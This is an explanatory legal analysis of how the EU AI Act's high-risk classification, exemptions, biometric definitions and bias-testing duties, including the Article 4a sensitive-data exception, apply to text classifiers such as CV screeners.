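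The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another. For example, the high-risk rules apply to a program that rates the clarity of English prose if a company sells it to schools for marking essays, but not if the company sells it to bloggers.

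Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote the excluded use. This matters most for large language models, because a customer can have one perform almost any text task in Annex III by writing an instruction. On this reading, a vendor that advertises a "classify anything" service would be selling a high-risk system.

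Annex III covers eight areas, but only the specific uses it lists in each are high-risk. The table gives examples for every area except biometrics and critical infrastructure. Text classifiers are rarely used in critical infrastructure.

| Area | A text classifier with a listed use | A text classifier without one |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Marks students' essays | Suggests novels to library users |
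| Employment | Filters job applications, or rates employees by their emails | Sorts customers' emails by product |
| Essential services | Assesses claims for public benefits, or ranks emergency calls from transcripts | Routes complaints at a furniture shop |
| Law enforcement | Rates the reliability of a witness statement for the police | Looks for money laundering at an accounting firm |
| Migration | Assesses an asylum seeker's account for the authorities | Sorts a travel agency's questions about visas |
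| Justice and democracy | Helps a judge to interpret the facts of a case | Finds names to remove from judgments before publication |

In the Commission's example, an accounting firm checks for money laundering because the law obliges it to, so it acts on its own behalf and not on behalf of the police. If the police hired the same firm to analyse messages for an investigation, the classification could change.

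Human involvement makes no difference at this step. An essay-marking program is on the list even if a teacher confirms every mark, because the program's purpose is the same. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot offer that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

A classifier can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), as a regulated product or a safety component of one. For example, software that reads patients' messages and decides who needs urgent treatment may be a medical device. If the law requires an outside body to assess that device, the software is high-risk and the Article 6(3) exemptions do not apply.

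### Step 3: the four exemptions

Some systems have a use on the list but barely affect anyone's case. Article 6(3) exempts a system if its provider intends it only to do one of the following:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group that the child would join.
- Improve the result of a finished human activity, for example by pointing out contradictions in a decision that an official has drafted. The improvement may not change anyone's rights or legal position.
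- Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. The Act's preamble mentions checking a teacher's grades for inconsistencies.
- Prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefit claim. A system that recommends how to decide the claim does more than prepare.

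One exemption is enough. The Commission wants authorities to interpret all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

An authority could use the exemption for pattern detection to find discrimination by its own staff. For example, a benefits office might check whether its officials refuse more claims from one district than from another with similar claims. The Commission accepts this kind of tool if it analyses only completed decisions and does not propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate individual officials.

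Most text classifiers would have to rely on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Recital 53 of the Act gives the example of a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories", which by itself could describe any text classifier. The European Commission narrows the exemption considerably in paragraph 93 of the draft. A system does not qualify if it makes a value judgement about data relevant to a decision, labels material "useful" or "less useful", or gives material a score or a rank.

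The Commission illustrates the difference with visa files. Software may scan the documents, put them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", mark exact duplicates, and flag an incomplete form so that the office can return it. It may not hide documents, rank them by merit or suggest whether the applicant is credible.

Read literally, paragraph 93 would exclude far too many classifiers from the exemption, because most calculate a score for every category before choosing one. A document sorter might give a page 0.97 for "passport" and 0.02 for "travel ticket". If any score counted, the exemption would not cover even the example in Recital 53. A better test is what the score measures. The probability that a page comes from a passport does not measure the merits of the application, while a credibility score is a judgement on the applicant.

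### Linked systems count as one

Developers often build text software as a chain of small programs. One extracts the text, a second sorts it, a third summarises it and a fourth makes a recommendation. The first three might each qualify for an exemption if described separately.

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the provider must assess such a chain as a single system if its combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If the chain as a whole serves a use listed in Annex III, the exemptions no longer apply to its parts. The same applies to AI agents that divide a task among themselves.

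The rule makes sense for discrimination, because an early stage can introduce a bias that a later stage passes on. Suppose one program files the documents in benefit claims, and another recommends refusing every claim with a missing document. The first program misfiles a document in 10% of claims from people writing in a second language and in 2% of other claims. Even if every claimant sent complete papers, the second program would wrongly recommend refusal five times as often for the second-language writers. Testing the second program alone would not reveal this disparity, because that program treats all claims with missing documents the same way.

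Under paragraph 76, components that are genuinely separable can be assessed separately. A program that scans old claims for an archive does not become high-risk just because the same office also uses a ranking tool. The position of a vendor that sells only a filing program is less clear. The program may be as harmless as the visa example, but its output will often be used in someone's decision, and a customer may connect it to a recommendation tool that the vendor has never seen. The vendor's best protection is to state clearly what the program is for and which connections it does not support.

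### Step 4: profiling removes the exemptions

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision. The Commission divides the GDPR's definition of profiling into three elements in paragraphs 109 to 112:

- The processing is automated.
- It uses personal data.
- Its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

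All three are required. An AI system always meets the first, and a classifier that processes letters from identifiable people nearly always meets the second. The result then depends on whether the classifier evaluates the writer or only handles the letter.

A public office that receives benefit claims in several languages might use a classifier to detect the language of each letter and send it to the right translator. This processes personal data but does not evaluate anyone. If the office also uses the wording of a letter to estimate whether the claimant is honest, it is profiling. According to the Commission, sorting people by known characteristics such as age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. It depends on whether the purpose of the sorting involves predicting or concluding something about them. By the same reasoning, customs software that assesses the risk of a consignment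 from its route and contents does not profile the trader named in the paperwork.

Most uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, so the profiling rule limits the exemptions mainly to tools that file, format or search. Even software with a good purpose, such as finding inconsistent hiring decisions, loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Providers can save work by checking for profiling first, because none of the four exemptions applies to a tool that profiles people.

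Profiling does not make a system high-risk under the AI Act if the system's purpose is outside Annex III. For example, a classifier that a company uses to predict from millions of posts who will buy running shoes is not high-risk, even though the GDPR closely regulates such large-scale profiling.

### Who checks the provider's conclusion

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before it sells the system, it must document its reasons, including which exemption it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which EU legislators call crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, the authority can order corrections and fine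 the provider.

These duties apply only to providers that accept that their system has a use listed in Annex III. A provider that concludes its use is not listed has nothing to register. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe their products as outside the list rather than claim an exemption that an authority could look up. The broad reading of intended purpose in paragraph 12 limits this, but an authority can apply it only after noticing the product.

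### Why "biometric" matters for text

Software can infer much the same things about people from their words as from their faces or voices. The AI Act treats these inferences very differently, because most of its bans and high-risk categories concerning emotions and sensitive characteristics cover only systems that use biometric data.

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. When a customer types a complaint into a web form, the words are not biometric data, but the typing rhythm can be, since the European Commission counts it as behavioural biometrics, along with gait and voice.

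In the draft's examples, a system uses biometric data if it infers emotions from the way a person types, but not if it infers them from typed text to define the style or tone of an article. The Commission also classes stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, as non-biometric. It describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, which fits typing rhythm much better than writing style. However, writing style could also be considered a behavioural characteristic, and one distinctive enough to help identify an anonymous author.

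The AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, so the type of input affects whether a system is high-risk. A call centre that measures the pitch and volume of customers' voices to detect anger is using a high-risk system. If it looks for anger in chat messages instead, the system is not high-risk, because the classifier processes only words. A program that transcribes a call and then analyses the transcript is a less clear case, but under the definition it should count as text analysis, provided the classifier receives no information about how the voice sounded.

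The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it together with the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only systems that use such data. On that reading, an employer may analyse the mood of staff emails without breaching Article 5, though the employer takes some risk until a court confirms it. Rating individual employees in this way would probably also fall under the employment uses in Annex III.

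The draft also gives the example of a content moderation tool, which scans text and pictures for illegal or inappropriate material. One of the tool's labels, such as extreme content, may reveal political opinions, but the tool is outside the biometric category because it does not sort by biometric data.

The following table compares inferences from words with the same inferences from biometric data. A text classifier in the second column can still be high-risk if it is used for another purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing asylum claims.

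| What the system infers | From words alone | From typing rhythm, voice or face | In the Article 9(1) GDPR list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's anger | Not high-risk as emotion recognition | High-risk | No |
| An employee's anger | Not prohibited, on the Commission's reading | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | No |
| Political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Not biometric categorisation | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | Yes |
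| Ethnic origin or health | Not biometric categorisation | High-risk | Yes |
| Gender or age | Not biometric categorisation | Not high-risk | No |

The ban on biometric categorisation covers "race" but does not mention ethnic origin, so the Commission treats airport cameras that sort passengers by inferred ethnic origin as high-risk rather than prohibited. This distinction is hard to defend, because EU equality law treats racial and ethnic origin as a single ground and it is hard to imagine a camera that could infer one without the other.

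The other weak distinction concerns gender. Under the draft, a shop that infers customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise its advertising is using a biometric categorisation system, but not a high-risk one. Annex III refers to "sensitive or protected" characteristics. The Commission relies on Recital 54, which ties that phrase to Article 9(1) of the GDPR, and Article 9(1) does not list gender. But sex is a protected ground in EU law, including for access to goods and services, and "protected" in Annex III could well mean the grounds that equality law protects. A recital cannot override the provision it explains, so a court might disagree with the Commission.

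The stated reason for treating biometrics differently from text is also weak. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a help page on the Act, high-risk status is appropriate because biometric data are a special category of personal data, but a letter about the writer's depression falls into a special category too. The Commission gives a better reason in the draft, where it doubts the scientific basis of emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That reason also applies to text, since people differ in how they write when they are angry.

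The strongest argument for the distinction is practical. People cannot easily change their gait or their face, and a camera can record both without their cooperation, but they have some choice about what they write. A rule for every system that infers something personal from words would also cover spam filters, search engines and most chatbots.

### The same classifier under both laws

The AI Act classifies a system by its use, while Article 9 of the GDPR applies based on the data being processed, so a classifier's status under one law tells a developer little about its status under the other. For example, a patients' forum might use a classifier to remove insults. Moderation is not in Annex III, so the system is not high-risk, but nearly every post it processes contains health data, and the forum needs an Article 9 exception to process those posts. By contrast, a program that marks essays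 on photosynthesis is high-risk, although the essays will rarely contain sensitive data.

A provider determines a system's risk level under the AI Act once, before the system goes on the market, and needs to reassess it only if the purpose or the rules change. Whether Article 9 of the GDPR applies can change with each new message. When a customer mentions chemotherapy, the furniture shop's complaint router stays outside Annex III, but the shop is then processing health data.

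The duty to look for bias comes with high-risk status, and that status does not depend on whether a system can infer or affect protected characteristics. A moderation tool that deletes more harmless posts in one dialect than in another may do more damage to an ethnic minority than an essay marker does, yet its provider has no duty under the high-risk rules to check for this bias. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the European Union's legislators acknowledge that harmful bias can also arise in AI systems that are not high-risk, such as risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from public services. They let providers of these other systems use sensitive data to test for bias under strict conditions, but do not oblige them to test.

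### Is the list too narrow or too broad?

The permit example supports the view that Annex III is too narrow. A person who needs a taxi licence to earn a living can lose as much from a biased score as a job applicant can. The list also leaves out private landlords who screen tenants by their letters, and platforms that decide whose posts stay online. Because the list is exhaustive, an authority cannot add a use just because it is equally harmful.

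The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and may add new ones by a delegated act, which is faster than amending the law. But Article 7 allows additions only within the eight existing areas, and only if their risks are at least as great as those of the uses already listed. Tenant screening might qualify as access to an essential private service. General content moderation does not fit well into any of the areas, so adding it would probably require new legislation.

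Classifiers outside the high-risk list still have to comply with the GDPR and equality law, and large platforms also with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. But equality law mostly takes effect after someone has suffered discrimination and can show it, while the high-risk rules are meant to make the provider look for discrimination beforehand.

Vendors, by contrast, complain that the high-risk category is too broad. The profiling rule applies however little a system contributes to a decision, the rule on linked systems can cover a simple sorting program, and a general-purpose tool may be high-risk because of uses its provider never had in mind. A small company could face the full requirements for a classifier that only suggests which of two officials should read a claim first, if it does so by predicting something about the claimant.

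The usual reply is that high-risk status is not a ban, and that a slight influence on each decision can add up. If a classifier delays claims from one group by two days, nobody may notice in a single case, but over 50,000 claims the group as a whole waits much longer. This argument seems right for systems that evaluate people, and it justifies the profiling rule better than it justifies treating every loosely marketed language model as high-risk.

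The Commission could exempt more systems from the high-risk category by adding or changing exemptions, if it has concrete and reliable evidence that a type of system poses no significant risk. But Article 6 allows it to amend only the list of four exemptions. The profiling rule is in the sentence after that list, and only Parliament and the Council can change it.

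## What the high-risk rules require on bias

From 2 December 2027, the provider of a CV classifier or another high-risk system listed in Annex III of the AI Act must look for bias while designing the system, before selling it, and for as long as customers use it. Articles 9, 10, 13, 15 and 72 specify what the provider must examine, correct and document, but not how equal the results for different groups must be.

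### Risk management

Article 9 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 9 of the GDPR, requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These risks include discrimination, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. According to *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), the initial draft of this article did not mention fundamental rights, and the Council added them in 2022.

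The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set beforehand. For example, it could decide not to release a CV classifier that wrongly rejects qualified second-language writers more than 1.2 times as often as other qualified applicants. If it chose the metric after the test, it could pick whichever one made the product look best.

### Examining the data

Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine training, validation and testing data for possible biases. The developer uses training data to fit the model, validation data to choose its settings, and testing data to measure how well the finished system works.

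The provider must also consider its assumptions about what the data measure. A developer who uses past recruiters' decisions as labels assumes that the recruiters invited the most suitable people. Counting the CVs from minority applicants in the dataset will not show whether that is true.

If a system is developed without training, Article 10(6) applies these requirements only to the testing data. It is unclear whether this helps a vendor whose CV classifier is a prompt to another company's large language model. The vendor has trained nothing, but Article 10(1) covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models" (European Commission, *Article 10*), and a language model is made with such techniques. The vendor can hardly examine training data it has never seen. Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical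 access it needs, but a small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get much.

On either reading, the vendor must examine its test CVs. The few sample CVs it puts in the instruction can also bias the results, but they are probably not training data, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters.

### Which biases count

The AI Act does not define bias, but Article 10(2)(f) limits the duty to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A classifier that prefers two-column CVs is statistically biased, but the provider can ignore this unless the preference is likely to have one of those effects, for instance because older applicants tend to use a single column.

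The phrase "discrimination prohibited under Union law" refers to the equality directives, so it has the same gaps as they do. The directives prohibit religious discrimination at work but not in lending, so a credit-scoring system that disadvantages a religious minority does not breach them. The provider must still examine that bias if it is likely to harm fundamental rights. The EU Charter prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, which include religion, language and property. Meding treats the list as complete, although "such as" suggests the grounds are examples. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Charter binds private companies. That may matter less here, because Article 10 covers bias likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights, whether or not the provider itself has breached them.

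National lists of protected grounds also differ. For example, Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France include trade union membership (Ruohonen, 2024, *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*). A vendor that checks only the grounds in the directives could therefore sell a classifier that French employers cannot lawfully use.

The reference to prohibited discrimination also brings in the justification test, because indirect discrimination is unlawful only if it has no objective justification. Suppose a classifier that scores job applicants' writing passes 20% of second-language writers and 32% of other applicants. The employer would have to show that good writing is a legitimate requirement for the job, that the score measures it, and that a less harmful method would not be enough. If another version of the classifier predicts job performance equally well but passes 28% of second-language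 writers and 31% of other applicants, the employer will struggle to defend the first version.

The provider has to examine the data before it knows which jobs its customers will fill. Meding warns that this may make testing by the provider alone incomplete or unsuited to the context. A cautious provider would treat any substantial disparity as a bias covered by the rules, reduce it as far as possible, and state in the instructions which jobs the writing score is meant for.

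### Correcting bias and collecting representative data

Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases the examination identifies. The provider can collect more CVs from an under-represented group, correct unreliable labels, or give some examples more weight in training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that deleting the protected characteristic is rarely enough, because proxies for it remain in the data.

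Equality law restricts the choice of measures. A lower pass mark for one ethnic group may equalise pass rates, but it treats individuals differently because of their ethnic origin. That is direct discrimination unless the narrow rules on positive action allow it.

Under Article 10(3), the data must be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough for it. The provider must also avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's summary of the article omits that qualification, saying that datasets must be free of errors, which no large collection of text could be. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Article 10(4) adds that the data must reflect the setting in which the system is meant to be used, so CVs from Dublin would be a poor basis for a classifier meant for Lisbon.

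A dataset can match the population and still be too small to test for bias. If 100 of 1,000 test CVs come from minority applicants and 30 of those applicants are qualified, a 10% wrongful rejection rate means three people, and one more mistake would raise the rate to 13%. To get a reliable result, the provider may need to make minority CVs a larger share of the test set than they are of real applications.

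### Accuracy for each group

Overall accuracy can hide poor results for a minority. A classifier that correctly classifies 92% of 900 majority applicants and 82% of 100 minority applicants is 91% accurate overall.

Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to cover, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. The Act does not explain when this is appropriate, but it probably always is for a system that ranks people.

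Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities, to also include the degrees of accuracy for specific groups and the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". Smaller companies may supply this information on a simplified form. Neither article gives job applicants a right to see these figures.

### Bias after the sale

If a CV classifier forwards 12 of 100 minority applicants and 288 of 900 others to a recruiter, minority applicants make up 10% of all applicants but only 4% of those the recruiter sees. If the classifier then learns from the recruiter's choices, it will have few examples of successful minority applicants and may forward even fewer in the next round.

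Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A vendor that freezes its model and releases a retrained version every year may fall outside this rule. It would still have to examine the new training data under Article 10(2)(f), which mentions outputs that influence later inputs.

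Bias can also appear without further learning, for example when an employer starts to receive applications from people whose CVs differ from those in the test data. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. The AI Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. According to its preamble, this gives providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the monitoring duty begins for Annex III systems.

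### No metric, threshold or list of groups

The provider has to choose its own fairness metric. It could compare the share of each group that passes, or the share of qualified people in each group whom the classifier wrongly rejects. Some common metrics are mathematically incompatible, so a classifier that looks fair on one may look unfair on another. Meding describes the risk of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks the metric that makes its system appear fair. The duty to define metrics before testing reduces this risk without removing it, because a developer often knows from earlier experiments which metric will favour its system.

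There are good reasons not to write a single threshold into the law. The best-known threshold is the American four-fifths rule, under which a pass rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. Ferrara argues that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. For example, if a classifier gives everyone the same 30% chance of passing, two or fewer people in a group of ten will pass about 38% of the time, and the group's rate will then be below four-fifths of 30%.

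EU equality law has no numerical threshold either. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that allowed only employees with two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The condition was met by 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women. The Court thought this gap did not on its face show indirect discrimination, but said even a smaller one might if it persisted for a long time. A fixed threshold in the AI Act could have led providers to believe they were safe from discrimination claims when they were not, but without one, a small vendor cannot easily tell when it has done enough to address bias.

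The missing list of groups is a particular problem for combinations of characteristics. In a hypothetical pool with 100 applicants in each of four groups, the classifier passes 40 younger women, 20 older women, 20 younger men and 40 older men. The pass rate is 30% for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants. Separate tests for sex and age therefore show no difference, even though older women pass at half the rate of older men.

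It is unclear whether Article 10 requires providers to test for bias against older women. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice declined to recognise discrimination on a combination of grounds where neither ground was enough by itself. A provider could therefore argue that a disparity affecting older women is not "prohibited under Union law", though it might still have a negative impact on fundamental rights.

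### When balanced data give unequal results

Meding finds a mismatch between the AI Act's rules and both equality law and computer science research on fairness. Article 10 focuses on a system's input data, while Article 15(4) covers biased outputs only when they feed back into the system. Equality law addresses how people are treated, and most technical fairness metrics measure outputs, so these metrics do not apply directly to the datasets in Article 10. Meding finds it unclear why the Act does not cover direct, indirect and intersectional discrimination consistently for both inputs and outputs.

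Bias often comes from the data, which is the argument for starting there, but balanced data do not guarantee equal results. Suppose 30% of the applicants in each group are qualified, and every label is correct. The classifier scores the qualified majority applicants at about 0.9 and the qualified minority applicants at about 0.7, because its training data included fewer CVs like theirs. Everyone else scores below 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.6, the classifier passes 30% of each group, but with a pass mark of 0.8, it passes 30% of the majority and nobody from the minority. Examining the training data would not reveal this, because the pass mark is not part of them.

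Examining inputs is therefore not enough to prevent discrimination, and the AI Act read as a whole probably requires more. A provider cannot judge whether a bias is "likely to lead to" discrimination without looking at what the system does with the data. Testing data are meant to be run through the system, Article 9 requires tests against defined metrics, and Annex IV requires metrics for discriminatory impacts. Meding is right about the emphasis of Article 10, but a provider would struggle to defend a bias examination that ignored outputs, given these provisions together. The Act has no rule on how large a difference in outputs may be.

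Meding also suggests that the AI Act could count as the more specific law. In that case, it would take precedence on the issues it covers, and equality law would govern unequal outputs. An employer still could not defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that its vendor had balanced the training data.

### The unfinished standard on bias

Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

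Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting most of the standards for the AI Act and are behind schedule. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

By October 2026, the Official Journal had listed one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the listing to 14 October. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the provider's internal procedures and responsibilities. It does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that the standard "changes everything".

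The standard on bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in November 2026. According to the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the standard covers bias from algorithm design as well as from data, so it could address a badly chosen pass mark. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system. That would be a weak test on its own, because a disparity can be unlawful even if both companies are content with it. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May.

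Standards bodies will thus make some of the choices that the legislators left open, and outsiders find it hard to follow their work. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to ensure that this work is more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Meding adds that standards must stay within the law they implement and can create a false sense of safety.

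Meanwhile, a developer has to work from the Act itself, but two documents can help. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) describes techniques for measuring bias. A document listed in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* deals with unwanted bias in classification and regression, so it applies directly to text classifiers. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, stresses that such documents are technical specifications, not standards. Following them creates no presumption of compliance, but it gives the developer a reasoned basis for its documented choices.

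### What the provider must know about groups

Most of these duties require information about who belongs to which group.

| Duty | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Which groups the system could harm, and how badly |
| Examining and correcting bias (Article 10(2)) | The group of each person in the data, to compare labels and results |
| Representative data (Article 10(3)) | Each group's share of the data and of the people the system will assess |
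| Accuracy by group (Article 13) | The group of each person in the test data |
| Feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | How results for each group change over time |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The groups of the people whose texts deployers process |

A provider can do some of the work without group labels. It can list likely risks from published research, question its assumptions about the training labels, and change the names on test CVs to see whether the scores change. But to find that a classifier rejects 18% of qualified minority applicants and 8% of other qualified applicants, it must know or estimate which applicants belong to the minority.

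Ruohonen suggests that the provider could use its legal obligation to look for bias as its GDPR basis for processing data on sex and age, which are not sensitive data. A provider that tests before December 2027 will probably need another basis, because the obligation does not apply until then. To process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, the provider also needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing it. Article 4a of the AI Act is meant to provide that exception.

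## The exception for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias

Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed companies and public bodies to use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and other sensitive characteristics to find and correct bias in AI systems, provided they meet all six of its conditions. Some of these conditions make bias tests harder to check or repeat, and the article does not make clear which other GDPR rules testers must still satisfy.

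### The debate before the AI Act

In a 2023 paper, Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, legal scholars at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception for bias testing. They thought explicit consent was the only existing exception that would sometimes work, and they knew of no national law that authorised such tests.

According to an IAPP article from early 2024, consent is often not enough. Pressure can make an applicant's consent invalid, and many people may refuse, which leaves an unrepresentative sample. A company that ran a Dutch dating app faced this problem when it wanted to check whether its algorithm disadvantaged non-white users. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the company could, and had to, adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination. But the GDPR gave the company no workable way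 to collect data on its users' ethnicity.

The AI Act of 2024 included an exception in Article 10(5), with safeguards that the European Parliament had added. It covered only providers of high-risk systems, so an employer that bought a CV classifier could not rely on the exception. Neither could the dating app, because Annex III does not list dating as a high-risk use.

In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2025) identified a second major limit. Providers could use sensitive data only to examine their training, validation and testing data, so the exception did not cover monitoring a system in use. Nobody ever relied on Article 10(5), because the AI Omnibus deleted it six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026.

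### How "strictly necessary" returned

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, open to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The proposal also loosened the test for processing from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the wider scope in principle, reasoning that no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one and that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the test itself does. But they wanted strict necessity restored for everyone. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception limited to biases serious enough to justify using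 sensitive data, with examples in the preamble.

They also objected to the word "may" in the Commission's second paragraph because it left unclear whether the legislators meant to extend the duty to look for bias as well as the permission. If so, they argued, the text should state this plainly.

Parliament and the Council restored the strict necessity standard, as the law firm Lewis Silkin confirms in its summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They also added the example of scoring tools for public permits and a sentence stating that the second paragraph creates no duty to test.

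The two data protection bodies got less of what they wanted on the seriousness of the harm. The adopted text limits the second paragraph to the kinds of bias that Article 10(2)(f) covers for high-risk systems, but it does not say how serious the harm must be.

### What strict necessity means

The Court of Justice has developed the test of strict necessity in cases on the right to data protection. In *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients online, it held that a measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would still contribute effectively to the aim. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive on storing telephone and internet records, partly because the directive lacked precise rules limiting the interference to what was strictly necessary.

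Van Bekkum concludes that a provider testing for bias has to define which biases it is looking for and how the sensitive data will help. He adds that it should prefer methods that use less data and keep the data only as long as it needs to, because the risk of a leak grows with time. He notes that this standard is demanding because methods for preventing discrimination are still immature and it is hard to prove that any one of them is the least intrusive.

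A vendor that wants to test for ethnic bias therefore shouldn't also ask about religion in case the answers prove useful. It must also justify the number of people it asks, which depends on the size of the gap it wants to find. If a classifier passes 12% of minority applicants and 32% of others, a test with about 70 people from each group has an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 28% and 31%, the vendor needs about 3,600 people from each group. The vendor doesn't know the gap in advance, so it has to decide the smallest gap that would be too serious to miss and calculate the sample size from that.

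### Conditions (a) to (c): other data, security and access

Under condition (a), a developer may use sensitive data only if it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, so it has to consider these alternatives first. One alternative, swapping the names on test CVs, may show whether a classifier reacts to names, but provides little evidence of how the classifier treats second-language writing.

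Van Bekkum illustrates the need for real data with an example based on the Dutch agency that pays student grants. The agency wants to find students who falsely claim to live away from their parents. It selects them by type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Any of these criteria, alone or combined, could be a proxy for ethnicity. To find out, the agency has to compare them with the students' actual ethnic origin. Public statistics by postcode would probably not be good enough, because they describe all residents, not only grant recipients. In the real audit behind the example, the auditors had no sensitive data and could test only for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect.

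Condition (a) can also be circular. A developer usually needs a smaller set of real records to copy patterns from when generating realistic synthetic data. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider may need the exception just to create the synthetic data.

Condition (b) requires technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. A vendor could store applicants' ethnic origin in an encrypted table under code numbers, and allow only its test program to match those numbers to CVs. Pseudonymisation works better for tables than for text, because a CV without a name may still identify its author through the employers and schools it lists. If the sensitive fact is in the text itself, such as a position in a church choir, the vendor cannot store it separately and must protect the whole collection of CVs.

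Condition (c) limits access to authorised people bound by confidentiality and requires the developer to control and document that access. A large company can give the task to a separate team. In a firm with five employees, the person who runs the bias test may also handle customers' CVs and be able to recognise the applicants behind the code numbers.

### Condition (d): no access by other parties

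Condition (d) prohibits transmitting or transferring the sensitive data to other parties, or otherwise giving them access. This reduces the risk of leaks but makes independent audits difficult, because an outside auditor who cannot see which applicants belong to which group cannot recalculate the vendor's figures. The auditor also cannot rely on Article 4a itself, which covers only providers and deployers. A university or campaign group that wants to test someone else's classifier needs another exception, such as consent or research.

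The ban's scope depends on the words "other parties", which the AI Act doesn't define. The GDPR uses a similar term, "third party", which excludes processors that work on the controller's instructions. If Article 4a follows the GDPR, a vendor may hire an auditor as its processor, or keep the data on rented servers. Read literally, "other parties" includes both the auditor and the server company. The literal reading would make the exception almost useless to small firms, which seldom own servers, and that is a good argument against it. But the legislators chose a different term from the GDPR's and added "otherwise accessed", so a cautious vendor will not assume that a processor contract is enough to avoid the ban.

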